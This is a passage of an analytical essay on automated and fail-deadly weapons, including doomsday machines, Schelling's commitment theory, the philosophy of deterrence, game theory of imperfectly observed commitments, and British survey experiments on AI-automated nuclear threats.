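The designer then has to decide what the drone will do when it loses its signal. If it lands or turns back, the enemy can use a jammer as an off-switch. If it continues to its target, the enemy can't stop it by jamming the signal, but the owner can't call off the attack either. A weapon that attacks when it loses contact is called fail-deadly, the opposite of fail-safe.

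The war in Ukraine has made this an everyday engineering problem. Both sides use many small attack drones that a pilot flies by watching video from an onboard camera. The radio link is often weakest near the target, where there may be a jammer and the drone drops low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal. One solution is to let the pilot mark a target on the screen while the video still works, then have software on the drone track it and steer the rest of the way.

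Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent cuts the average number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to between one and two. Even if these figures are optimistic, an army short of drones and pilots would find it hard to give up such an improvement to keep an off-switch.

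In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled nearby in trucks. Ukraine's security service said some drones lost their signal and switched to artificial intelligence, which flew them along a planned route to their targets. People had chosen the targets in advance, but they could not have called off a drone once it lost its signal.

This loss of control is usually brief. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, and even a pilot with a perfect link might not change his mind in that time. The loss matters more if the drone flies for an hour without contact or searches for targets itself, because the situation on the ground has more time to change.

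Designers can get around jamming without giving up control, however. Both armies also fly drones that unspool a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio. The pilot can break off the attack until the last moment. The fibre adds weight, limits the drone's range and can snag or break, so it suits only some missions.

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further instructions from an operator before continuing. The directive applies the department's ethical principles for AI, which call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in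 unintended ways.

None of this requires the radio link to survive jamming. A drone that loses contact could satisfy the rule about time and area by ending its attack after ten minutes or when it leaves a marked zone, much as some landmines destroy themselves when a timer runs out. The directive also calls for designers to guard against unauthorised people interfering with the weapon, and a radio command to deactivate it is an obvious target. An enemy can't use a forged command to stop a drone that relies only on a timer, but if the owner changes his mind after two minutes, he has to wait another eight for the drone to stop.

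## Giving up the switch to make a threat believable

Dr. Strangelove leaves out the off-switch because the owner might use it. His reasoning goes roughly like this.

1. Once an enemy has attacked, retaliation does the defender no good, as Kahn's president would see when he calmed down.
2. The attacker knows this.
3. He may therefore not believe a threat that the defender is free to drop after the attack.
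4. If the defender has visibly given up that freedom, the attacker has to expect retaliation. He doesn't attack, and nobody has to retaliate.

Strategists call this commitment, which means removing or penalising one's own later options so that others will expect a certain response. Its best-known theorist is the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he imagines a government that publishes a code of etiquette for the Soviet bloc and threatens general war over any breach, much as Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine would. If the government could really bind itself, he writes, it wouldn't even be crazy to do so, because by arranging things so that "we might have to blow up the world, we would not have to."

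His two conditions were that the Soviets understand what would follow from breaking the rules and that they be in control of themselves. He also thought the threat would be hard to make believable, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think it over and give them what his children called "one more chance".

### The game with and without the machine

Suppose the defender already has enough buried bombs to kill everyone and only has to decide whether a person or a machine will set them off. The numbers are illustrative.

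| What happens | Value to the attacker | Value to the defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +50 | −100 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting with the last move. Without the machine, the defender moves last. He has already lost 100 and would lose 1,000 instead if he retaliated, so he doesn't. The attacker foresees this and attacks, because attacking gains him 50 and holding back gains him nothing.

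With the machine, the defender can no longer choose whether to retaliate. The attacker would get −1,000 for attacking and 0 for staying at home, so he stays at home. The defender has no more bombs than before and has only lost a choice, yet he ends up with 0 instead of −100.

But the attacker may not be sure what a human defender will do. If he thinks retaliation has probability r, attacking is worth

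50 × (1 − r) − 1,000 × r

This is positive only if r is below about 4.8 per cent. An attacker who sees one chance in 20 that the survivors will retaliate out of grief, rage or confusion should hold back. The argument for the machine therefore holds only if the defender would almost certainly not retaliate without it, rather than just be reluctant to, and the attacker is confident of that.

### Throwing away the steering wheel

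People often credit Schelling with an illustration based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and whoever swerves loses face. Suppose a driver who swerves alone loses 1, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and both lose 100 if they crash. If both swerve, neither gains or loses. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, and going straight is the better choice only if the other is less than 1 per cent likely to go straight too.

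One driver now pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window. He will certainly go straight, so the other driver's best reply is to swerve. This works only if the other driver sees him do it and can still steer.

Schelling's chapter uses older examples. An army burns the bridge behind it so that the enemy can't hope it will run. Xenophon, expecting an attack, placed his Greek soldiers with their backs to an impassable ravine, but he left the defenders a way out when he had to charge a hill himself. Schelling compares these tactics to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", under which responsibility for a collision falls on the party that could still have prevented it when the other no longer could. He argues that when both sides dread the collision, the side that leaves this last chance to its opponent often has the advantage.

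The Soviets in *Dr. Strangelove* build a doomsday machine they can't shut off, which leaves the Americans with the last clear chance to avert disaster. The American president wants to call off the attack, but he can't reach Major Kong, whose bomber is still heading for a Soviet target. Neither government can stop what follows, though only the Soviets gave up control deliberately.

### Leaving something to chance

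Leaders have sometimes claimed that their weapons would respond more automatically than they really would. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold its position in Berlin, they would burn and "our rockets will fly automatically". His colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling, who tells the story, thought the United States should get a less eccentric strategy for the $50 billion a year it spent on defence.

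During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would answer any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union", although his official policy was to keep responses in proportion. Schelling did not find the threat entirely incredible. He added that even if Kennedy had promised moderation, a single warhead exploding in North America might have set off all-out war, because no government can guarantee that it will stay calm.

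A government can use that uncertainty by doing something that creates a real risk of war, such as putting bombers on alert or giving local commanders more freedom to act. The opponent can end the risk by backing down. The government doesn't have to promise certain destruction, which nobody believes, or build a machine that guarantees it. Schelling described this approach in "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960.

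With the payoffs above, a 6 per cent risk of retaliation is enough to deter a rational attacker, who would expect 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 1,000 = −13 from attacking. If he attacks anyway, through stupidity or by mistake, the defender expects to lose 0.94 × 100 + 0.06 × 1,000 = 154. With a doomsday machine, retaliation is certain and the defender would lose 1,000. The machine deters a rational attacker no better than the 6 per cent risk does, and it makes the defender's expected loss from a foolish or mistaken attack more than six times as large.

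A government can also respond to small provocations by raising the risk in steps and lowering it again, which a machine with a fixed trigger can't do. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategic threats, describes how an opponent can wear down a tripwire with "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to set it off. An enemy who knew that Kahn's computer was set to respond to five nuclear explosions could set off four without triggering it.

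History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* makes the obvious objection that such a threat really does leave disaster to chance. If each crisis carries a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one of 30 crises will end in war. Leaders also cannot set the risk at a chosen level. McDermott traces much of it to differences in how well leaders tolerate risk, control their emotions and recover from setbacks, and neither leader can be sure what the other is thinking. This uncertainty makes the danger believable, but it also means that a president who wanted a 6 per cent risk might get 1 or 30 per cent.

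### What the machine has to achieve

Whether the machine is worth building depends on four numbers. Without it, let a be the chance of an attack in a given year and C the cost of one. The expected yearly loss is a × C. With it, let b be the chance of attack that remains, f the chance of a false trigger, and D the cost of the destruction that follows either. The loss becomes approximately

(b + f) × D

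If a is 1 per cent and C is 100, the loss without the machine is 1 a year. If D is 1,000, the machine reduces the loss only when b + f is below 0.1 per cent a year. This is Kahn's tenfold condition again, except that false triggers now count toward the limit.

Suppose the machine cuts the chance of attack from 1 per cent a year to 0.05 per cent. That leaves 0.05 per cent for false triggers, or one in 2,000 years. If the sensors pick up ten events a year that look like an attack, the computer can mistake no more than one in 20,000 of them for a real one. Nobody could confirm this by watching the machine run, because even if it never went off by mistake, its owner would need about 6,000 years of operation to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was low enough.

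The right value for D is debatable. The less a designer cares about other people, the lower D will be and the better the machine will look. If the machine would end the human race and the designer counts all the people who would otherwise have lived, D might be 100,000, and b + f would have to stay below 0.001 per cent. A ruler who cares only about his own country, and thinks an attack would destroy most of it anyway, might put D at 120 and accept a combined risk of over 0.8 per cent.

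If false triggers occur in 0.2 per cent of years and an off-switch lets the owner stop nine out of ten of them, the weapon fires by mistake in 0.02 per cent of years.

| Design | Remaining chance of attack | Chance of an unstopped false trigger | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Machine with no switch | 0.05% | 0.2% | 2.5 |
| Machine with a secret switch | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.7 |
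| Machine with a known switch | 0.5% | 0.02% | 5.2 |

A secret switch lowers f without raising b, because the enemy acts on what he believes about the machine. A known switch may raise b, because the enemy can hope that the owner will also use it after a real attack. The last row assumes that the owner won't use it then. If he did, he would lose 100 in nine attacks out of ten and 1,000 in the tenth, and the yearly loss would fall to about 1.15, which is still slightly worse than having no machine.

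The 0.5 per cent in that row may be too pessimistic. If a known off-switch fails one time in ten, an attacker still faces a 10 per cent chance of destruction even when he is sure that the owner will try to switch the weapon off. In the attack game, less than 5 per cent was enough to deter him. An off-switch that everyone knows to be unreliable therefore leaves the owner with a threat that leaves something to chance, and only a switch that works more than about 95 per cent of the time would spoil the deterrent.

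On these numbers, the best design is a machine that its owner can secretly stop and everyone else believes is unstoppable. But engineers have to build the switch and officers have to know how to use it, and any of them might reveal that it exists.

### Intending something that would be wrong to do

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagines a Nation N that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to retaliate. N has to mean the threat, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or spies. Yet if the attack came, N would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps add enough fallout to finish off the human race.

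Kavka draws three uncomfortable conclusions. One is that N can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. The intention itself does good by influencing the enemy, and if it succeeds, N never carries it out. This conclusion conflicts with most people's assumption that intending a wrong act is also wrong.

Kavka also argues that a rational and good person couldn't form the intention to retaliate. He knows that when the time came he would have decisive reasons not to, and he can't get round this by pledging to do it anyway. Kavka draws the odd conclusion that such a person ought to try to corrupt himself. He might enrol in a re-education programme that would make him care more about retribution than about innocent lives. Kavka suspects that we would most admire somebody who sincerely tried this and failed.

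A government can avoid the problem by handing the decision to a person or machine that will retaliate. Kavka's examples are people known to be vengeful, machines programmed to respond automatically, and the defender's own corrupted future self. With a machine, nobody has to become a worse person to make the threat believable.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that a rational defender needed neither a machine nor corruption to make his threat believable. As MacIntosh (1991) reconstructs the argument in *Retaliation Rationalized*, it is rational to form the intention to retaliate if doing so best serves the defender's aims. Because forming the intention is rational, carrying it out is rational too, even though retaliation considered alone is pointless. A rational defender would therefore retaliate, and his enemies could count on it.

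Mark Vorobej, another philosopher, used Gauthier's rule to argue against him. A disposition to retaliate serves the defender best before an attack, but once the attack has happened, a disposition to hold back serves him better. If he should always act on the best disposition, he should then switch to holding back. A defender who can foresee this can't sincerely threaten to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour, who built game-theory models of deterrence, thought Gauthier's reasoning sensible only if an earlier commitment guarantees that the threat will be carried out.

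Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he compares threats with assurances, using two farmers. One assures his neighbour that if the neighbour helps with his harvest next week, he will return the favour a week later. If he keeps his word, he is still better off than if he had never given the assurance. Now suppose he threatens to stop maintaining a shared lane unless the neighbour helps with it. He has to carry out this threat only if it fails, and he then has no usable lane, which is worse than if he had made no threat and maintained it alone.

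A policy of making threats can still be rational. A firm that always punishes price-cutters may lose money on one occasion but gain overall. But no number of earlier successes can make up for a threat whose failure brings total disaster. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent "cannot sincerely and wittingly issue an apocalyptic threat."

A rational government that can't sincerely make the threat could still build a device to carry it out, which strengthens the case for a machine. Another of Kavka's puzzles, which Gauthier discussed, shows how their views differ. Someone will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to keep the money. Gauthier thought a rational person would form the intention and drink. Kavka thought drinking would be irrational, which makes the intention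 hard to form.

Gauthier suggested that even someone who sides with Kavka should be willing to spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin in the morning, if that would convince the millionaire. Like a doomsday machine, this arrangement leaves him no way to back out. Philosophers who disagree about whether a person who was free to back out would carry out the threat can agree that giving up that freedom may be worthwhile.

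### Lewis's reply

David Lewis, an American philosopher, answered Gauthier in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He saw no contradiction in saying that it is right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it, since these are different acts. An officer who stands ready to retaliate may be both a patriot for making the threat and a fiend for being willing to carry it out. Lewis called him "a man who does right and would do wrong" and left any overall verdict to believers in a last judgment.

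Lewis then argued that real nuclear deterrence doesn't involve the paradox. As a comparison, he described a Christian to whom the Devil offers seven other people's salvation in exchange for his own soul. The Christian shouldn't agonise over the offer, because the Devil has no power to save anyone. Lewis thought nuclear strategists make a similar mistake if they imagine a president who knows that nothing is left but vengeance.

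After an attack, a president would know there had been many explosions and roughly where some of them were, but not how much of his country would survive, how many weapons the enemy still had, or whether a limited counterattack might stop the war. Retaliation might be useless, or the only way to save what was left. He could therefore sincerely intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it would be right. Lewis thought this was frightening enough to deter an enemy, because even a careful strike on the enemy's remaining missiles would destroy much else.

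If Lewis is right, the case for the machine wrongly assumes that the defender already knows he will have no good reason to retaliate. He will learn the relevant facts only after the attack, and they might give him good reason to retaliate or show that he should do nothing. An automatic trigger fires regardless of them. Waiting has the same value here as in the off-switch game, where the robot does better by deferring to someone who will know more than it does.

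Lewis's argument works less well for a weapon that can only destroy everything. He agreed that an all-out salvo could only be vengeance. It is already clear that killing the whole human race would not help the survivors of the first attack.

### Is building it as bad as retaliating?

MacIntosh distinguishes building a doomsday machine from retaliating by hand. "You can arrange for what you can't directly intend", he writes. The builder, who switches the machine on in peacetime, takes a small risk of a terrible outcome to make war less likely, while a person who retaliates after an attack causes that outcome for certain and prevents nothing. Even if both dislike killing equally, he argues, only the builder has a reason that a humane person could accept.

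MacIntosh points out that nobody chooses to retaliate at the moment a doomsday device goes off. He still holds the owners responsible, because the retaliation is part of something they began when they installed the device.

Kavka distinguishes two ways of risking a death. A driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger knowingly risks killing somebody by accident. A mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang risks becoming someone who kills on purpose. Someone who builds a machine that cannot be shut off resembles the driver if it goes off by mistake, though with far more lives at stake. If it works as designed, he resembles neither, because the deaths aren't accidental and he makes no later decision to kill.

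Some moral defences of ordinary deterrence don't cover someone who builds a doomsday machine. Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, observes that a commander may be allowed to threaten an enemy with disproportionate retaliation that he wouldn't be allowed to carry out. The commander can still decide not to retaliate, whereas the builder can't make the threat without also arranging to carry it out. Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence*, discusses people who reject all-out nuclear war but accept nuclear weapons as a deterrent. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to use a nuclear weapon might keep one in a silo and never fire it, but he couldn't hold back an armed doomsday machine once it was triggered.

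An analogy with self-defence does little more to justify building the machine. Farrell's *Justification of Deterrent Violence* starts from the idea that if a wrongdoer forces someone to choose between harming him and being harmed, there is a case for making the wrongdoer bear the harm. This may justify harming the leaders who ordered an attack. But Lewis pointed out that most of the dead in Moscow or Warsaw would have been victims of those leaders too, and a doomsday machine would also kill the inhabitants of every neutral country.

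Building the machine is less bad than retaliating by hand if it makes catastrophe less likely, and the formula shows how hard that condition is to meet. A builder who doesn't know whether b + f is above or below 0.1 per cent doesn't know whether he is protecting people or endangering them. He has also given up the chance to refuse at the last moment, which a person with his finger on the button still has.

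### Attackers the machine can't deter

The game assumes an attacker who compares gains with losses and can control what his forces do. Suppose that one attack in ten would come from somebody else, such as a general like Ripper acting without orders, or a government that has misread its radar. If the original risk of attack is 1 per cent a year, these attacks account for 0.1 per cent a year, and the machine doesn't prevent any of them. They use up the machine's whole allowance even if it never triggers falsely.

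As in the film, the trigger may also misclassify an explosion. Five nuclear blasts could come from an enemy government, from terrorists, or from an accident at the defender's own weapons depot. A person would try to find out the cause before setting off the machine. The designer could make the computer wait for confirmation, but then the enemy might hope to destroy it during the delay, which would raise b.

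The calculation so far has compared the machine only with doing nothing, but it also has to beat the best alternative. Suppose that missiles on hidden submarines reduce the chance of attack to 0.2 per cent a year without making an attack any worse. The yearly loss is then 0.2, and b + f for the machine would have to stay below 0.02 per cent. Lewis thought that countries with large arsenals "just do not have any problem in looking scary". Kavka, too, conceded that bluffing will generally be promising, so that few real countries are in N's position. The best candidate for a machine would be a country whose weapons might survive a first strike but whose leaders probably wouldn't, because its enemy might reasonably expect no retaliation.

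### Deterrence without revenge

A defender who wants revenge badly enough can make a believable threat without a machine. In the attack game, retaliation takes him from −100 to −1,000. If revenge is worth more than 900 to him, he will retaliate by choice, and an enemy who knows this will expect it. He needs a machine only if someone else might make the decision.

Philosophers dispute whether a rational person could value revenge that highly. In *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, Kroon considers the view that a rational agent can't have senselessly destructive revenge as an end, because rationality takes more than efficiently pursuing whatever one wants. Lewis was more sympathetic to vengeful people. He thought the wish to avenge one's countrymen was inseparable from loving them, and he wouldn't reproach an Afghan patriot for it. But he couldn't excuse a nuclear salvo, because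 so little of it would hit the guilty.

After an attack, a builder who wanted only to deter has no further use for the machine and should stop it if he can, but one who built it for revenge wants it to work more than ever. Willingness to include a secret off-switch would therefore be a fair test of a builder's motives, if he could be sure it would stay secret. A builder who wants only to deter may still refuse the switch because he thinks the enemy will find out about it.

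## Whether the other side knows of the machine and believes in it

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) quotes Dr. Strangelove's complaint to the Soviet ambassador that the "whole point" of the doomsday machine is lost "if you keep it a secret!"

He is right about machines meant to deter, and a secret one is worse than none. On the earlier figures, if nobody knows about the machine, the chance of attack stays at 1 per cent a year, but each attack causes a loss of 1,000 instead of 100. With false triggers in 0.2 per cent of years, the expected yearly loss is (0.01 + 0.002) × 1,000 = 12, compared with 2.5 for a machine that the enemy believes in and 1 for no machine.

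The film's Soviets armed their machine before announcing it, so they took on its full risk without deterring anyone. An earlier announcement would also have given the Americans a reason to control their own forces better. A president who knew that one stray bomb would end the world might have cancelled Plan R, although Ripper might have found another way to order an attack.

The real Soviet Union later kept a semi-automatic retaliation system secret too. The secrecy makes more sense if the system was meant mainly to reassure Soviet leaders rather than to frighten American ones.

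An enemy can also believe in a machine that doesn't exist. In *Dr. Strangelove*, the ambassador mentions the American machine his government feared. The president says he never approved anything like that, and the ambassador replies that the source was the New York Times.

### Four things to believe

For the machine to deter him, an attacker has to think it reasonably likely that all of the following are true.

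- The machine exists.
- Its owner has switched it on.
- It has no hidden override that the owner could use after the attack.
- Its sensors will recognise the attack he is planning.

In the attack game, an attacker who stood to gain 50 or lose 1,000 held back if he thought the chance of retaliation was at least 4.8 per cent. Suppose he gives each of the four items on the list an even chance, assuming that the earlier ones are true. He then puts the chance of retaliation at 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent, so he still holds back even though he strongly doubts that the machine would retaliate.

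If the prize is worth 500 instead of 50, he holds back only if he thinks the chance of retaliation is at least 33 per cent, so he must be about 76 per cent sure of each item. A doubtful machine may stop a government from starting a war for a modest gain, but it is less likely to stop one that has a lot at stake, for example because it expects to be attacked if it waits.

An announcement helps mostly with the first two items. The third is harder because the best design in the earlier comparison was a machine with a secret off-switch, and the enemy can work that out as easily as the owner can. The more sensible he thinks the owner is, the more he should suspect a switch. Openness can backfire with the fourth, because the owner may have to reveal what the sensors measure to prove that they work, and an attacker could use this to fool or avoid them.

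### When the other side's view is slightly blurred

In economics, the first-mover advantage is the benefit of committing oneself before a rival acts. Huck and Müller (1998) point out in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* that Schelling had attached two conditions to it. The commitment has to be irreversible, and the rival has to learn of it reliably. Bagwell (1995) examined the second condition in *Commitment and observability in games* and concluded that even "a slight amount of noise" in what the rival observes eliminates the advantage.

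*Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) works through Bagwell's example. The payoffs below are from that example, but the labels are changed to describe a weapon. Each cell lists the owner's payoff first and his opponent's second.

| | Opponent backs down | Opponent presses on |
|---|---|---|
| Owner removes the switch | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Owner keeps the switch | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

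Whatever the opponent does, the owner gets one point more by keeping the switch, which is realistic because a switch is useful after a false trigger. The opponent prefers to back down if the switch is gone and press on if it is still there. If he can see perfectly whether the switch is there, the owner removes it, the opponent backs down, and the owner gets 5 points. The owner gets 4 if the opponent can't see this at all, because the owner then keeps the switch and the opponent presses on.

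Now suppose the opponent is certain the owner will remove the switch, and has spies whose reports are correct 99 times in 100. If they report that the switch is still there, he concludes that they are wrong and backs down anyway. But if he is going to back down whatever they report, the owner can keep the switch and get 6. The opponent can foresee this, so his certainty was unjustified. If both sides act predictably, the only stable outcome is that the owner keeps the switch and the opponent ignores his spies and presses on, as he would if he had none.

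Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on both sides acting predictably. If they may choose at random, the game has another equilibrium (a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own). In that equilibrium, with spies who are right 99 per cent of the time, the owner removes the switch with probability 99 per cent. The opponent always backs down when the spies report that the switch is gone, and about 49 per cent of the time when they report that it is still there. The owner averages 4.99, almost as much as with a perfectly visible commitment.

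With spies who are right 90 per cent of the time, the owner still averages 4.88. Turocy finds that such an equilibrium exists as long as the reports are at least 75 per cent accurate. If they are less accurate than that, but still better than a guess, the commitment fails and the owner is back to 4.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in which the owner hardly ever removes the switch, so there must be a reason for players to settle on the favourable one. Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that picks it out. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that with more players, and for all but exceptional payoffs, at least one of the outcomes under perfect observation approximately survives when observation is slightly noisy. Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*,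 found a setting in which this does not hold, because the first mover must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price.

Huck and Müller tried the game on students in Berlin, with 20 first movers in each of three groups. Each student played five rounds, against a new opponent every time. When the signal was wrong 1 per cent of the time, 19 of the 20 first movers committed themselves in the last round. When it was wrong 10 per cent of the time, no more than half did so in the first round, but 14 did in the last. That is strong evidence against Bagwell's prediction, at least for experienced players. (With a perfect signal the number in the last round was also 14, which Huck and Müller put down mainly to boredom.)

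The students had time to learn, however, because after each round the second movers opened an envelope and found out what the first mover had really done. Huck and Müller concede that the first-round choices under 10 per cent noise would have supported Bagwell. A nuclear crisis is more like the first round than a later one, since nobody has been through it before and the loser may not get another chance.

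The opponent may also have to pay to find out whether the machine exists. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the first mover destroys the value of commitment. An opponent who is sure what he will find won't pay to check, and if he isn't going to check, the owner has no reason to commit himself. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational. Governments spend heavily on spying, so they evidently aren't certain enough of what they will find to stop checking.

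### A steering wheel and a computer program

A steering wheel lying in the road is good evidence that a driver can't swerve, because the other driver can see it and knows that a car can't be steered without one. An override in a computer program is harder to find, since it might be a few lines among millions or a password that only one person knows. A machine with an override behaves like one without until somebody uses it. A test launch would prove that the machine can fire, but not that its owner is unable to stop it.

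In *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, Conitzer (2016) considers games in which an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's action but not others. An automated arsenal would fit this description well. Satellites can photograph silos and antennas, and spies may learn that a control computer exists, but the commitment depends on its program having no shutdown command. The enemy's information on that point may be little better than chance, far below the 75 per cent accuracy that the owner needed in Bagwell's example.

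The owner could in theory publish the machine's program, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, think this highly unlikely because an enemy might find a weakness in it. Even if the owner published it, the enemy would have to confirm that the machine was running that program, and keep confirming it, since an engineer can change software overnight.

This makes bluffing attractive, because a government that falsely claims to have automated its weapons can frighten opponents who believe it, without risking a false trigger. If 10 out of 100 governments have built the machine and say so, and 30 of the other 90 lie, a claim to have one is 25 per cent likely to be true. That is more than enough to deter the attacker who wants a prize worth 50, but not the one who wants 500. If all 90 lied, the figure would fall to 10 per cent, which would still deter the first attacker.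 A government may therefore not need to build the machine in the cases where it would be easiest to justify as a deterrent.

Political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz suggest several things that could make a leader's claim to have such a machine more believable. Recent progress in AI has made the machine technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war may seem desperate enough to build one, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals may seem glad to bypass them. Announcing the machine publicly puts the leader's reputation at stake, because people will be slower to believe him next time if spies catch him lying. Intercepted messages might also confirm that he is telling the truth.

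These are reasons to believe that a machine exists and is switched on, but they do little to show that it has no hidden override. The desperate leader and the suspicious autocrat both have good reasons to want one. An autocrat who doesn't trust his generals may not trust his programmers either, and so may want a way to stop the machine they built.

### Asking citizens and Members of Parliament

No government has openly tried to coerce another with an automated nuclear launch system, so there is no record to study. Schwartz and Horowitz instead ran three survey experiments in Britain, and registered their predictions before collecting the data. *Delegating Destruction*, published in the journal *International Organization* in January 2026, reports the results. An earlier version, *Out of the Loop* (2025), gives some figures in more detail.

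The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, which the other NATO members are bound by treaty to defend. Putin announces that Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

In the first survey, 800 British citizens each read one of two versions of a scenario. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he had announced that Russian AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. The automated version added that Russia had turned the system on.

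To measure the credibility of the threat, Schwartz and Horowitz then asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also asked whether Britain should join in crossing it, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

The second survey, of about 1,060 citizens, left out the sentences about who would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz thought those sentences rather strong, because a real system might well have an override. The third survey used the same milder wording with 117 Members of Parliament. Because there were so few MPs, each one answered for both versions, in random order. The table shows the effect of automation in each survey.

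| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 39.1% against 38.5%, not a significant difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 28.2% against 26.3%, not a significant difference |

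In the first survey, 20 per cent of those who read about the computer strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read about Putin. But between 42 and 47 per cent still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz had also predicted that automation would make people feel more threatened by Russia, more supportive of military spending and more attached to Britain's own nuclear weapons. The first survey found no significant difference on any of these, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already pushed the answers close to their limits.

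(In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, they put the rise in credibility among the public at over 13 points, in a sample of more than 1,000. That may be the figure from the second survey. They call changes of 9 to 13 points "meaningful but modest".)

The 2025 version also reports results for a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague threat, 38.5 per cent after the explicit one and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. For them, nearly all of the increase came from mentioning nuclear weapons, which a leader can do without building an automated system.

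### Why the MPs were readier to back down

Oddly, automation made the MPs less willing to risk a nuclear attack, even though it didn't make them think one was much more likely.

The first half of this is probably real. The sample was small, but the difference of about four points between the vague threat and the explicit one was still statistically significant, so a 12-point effect like the one among the public would almost certainly have shown up. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public, but add that the average MP is far from an expert. The wording doesn't explain the gap, because the second public survey used the same wording and still found an effect on credibility. But each MP had answered the same question twice, and some may have repeated their first number to seem consistent.

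The second half is less secure. Nine per cent of 117 is only ten or eleven people, and the shift on the full seven-point scale of support was 0.18 points. The 2025 version gives a p-value of about 0.04 for that shift, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about 4 per cent of the time if automation had no effect. The test appears to be one-sided, counting only differences in the predicted direction. That is defensible for a registered prediction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

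Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations for the effect, if it is real. First, the MPs may have made the same best guess about both threats but been less sure of the one about the computer, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with it. The harm from backing down is limited, while the harm from nuclear war is potentially infinite, so the less certain an MP felt, the more attractive it was to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal.

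Uncertainty about a probability doesn't by itself give an MP more reason to back down, however. Suppose one MP is sure that the chance of nuclear use is 39 per cent, and another thinks it equally likely to be 9 or 69 per cent. If nuclear use would mean a loss of 1,000, both expect to lose 390. The second MP has more reason to back down only if he gives extra weight to the bad case, for example by planning for 69 per cent and a loss of 690. Many people think this way about unfamiliar dangers, but the MPs gave single percentages, and Schwartz and Horowitz didn't ask how sure they were.

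Pascal's argument also proves too much. If nuclear war were infinitely bad, a 38.5 per cent chance that Putin would start one would already be decisive, and automation could add nothing.

Their second explanation is that an MP who backed down could more easily justify it to voters by pointing to an unprecedented machine. This would apply to politicians but not to the public. It fits the second public survey, where automation made the threat more credible but had no significant effect on support for crossing the line. It fits the first survey less well, because the public also became less willing to cross the line. In the second survey, the effect on support was still in the predicted direction, so citizens and MPs may not really have differed.

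A third possibility is that the MPs expected a computer to fire more weapons than a person would. Schwartz and Horowitz asked about the chance of "at least one" nuclear weapon. A person who has fired one can stop and negotiate, but an MP might doubt that a computer would, so the same 39 per cent chance could mean a worse war. This would explain the split without any special attitude to uncertainty, and a survey could test it by asking MPs how many weapons they expected Russia to fire.

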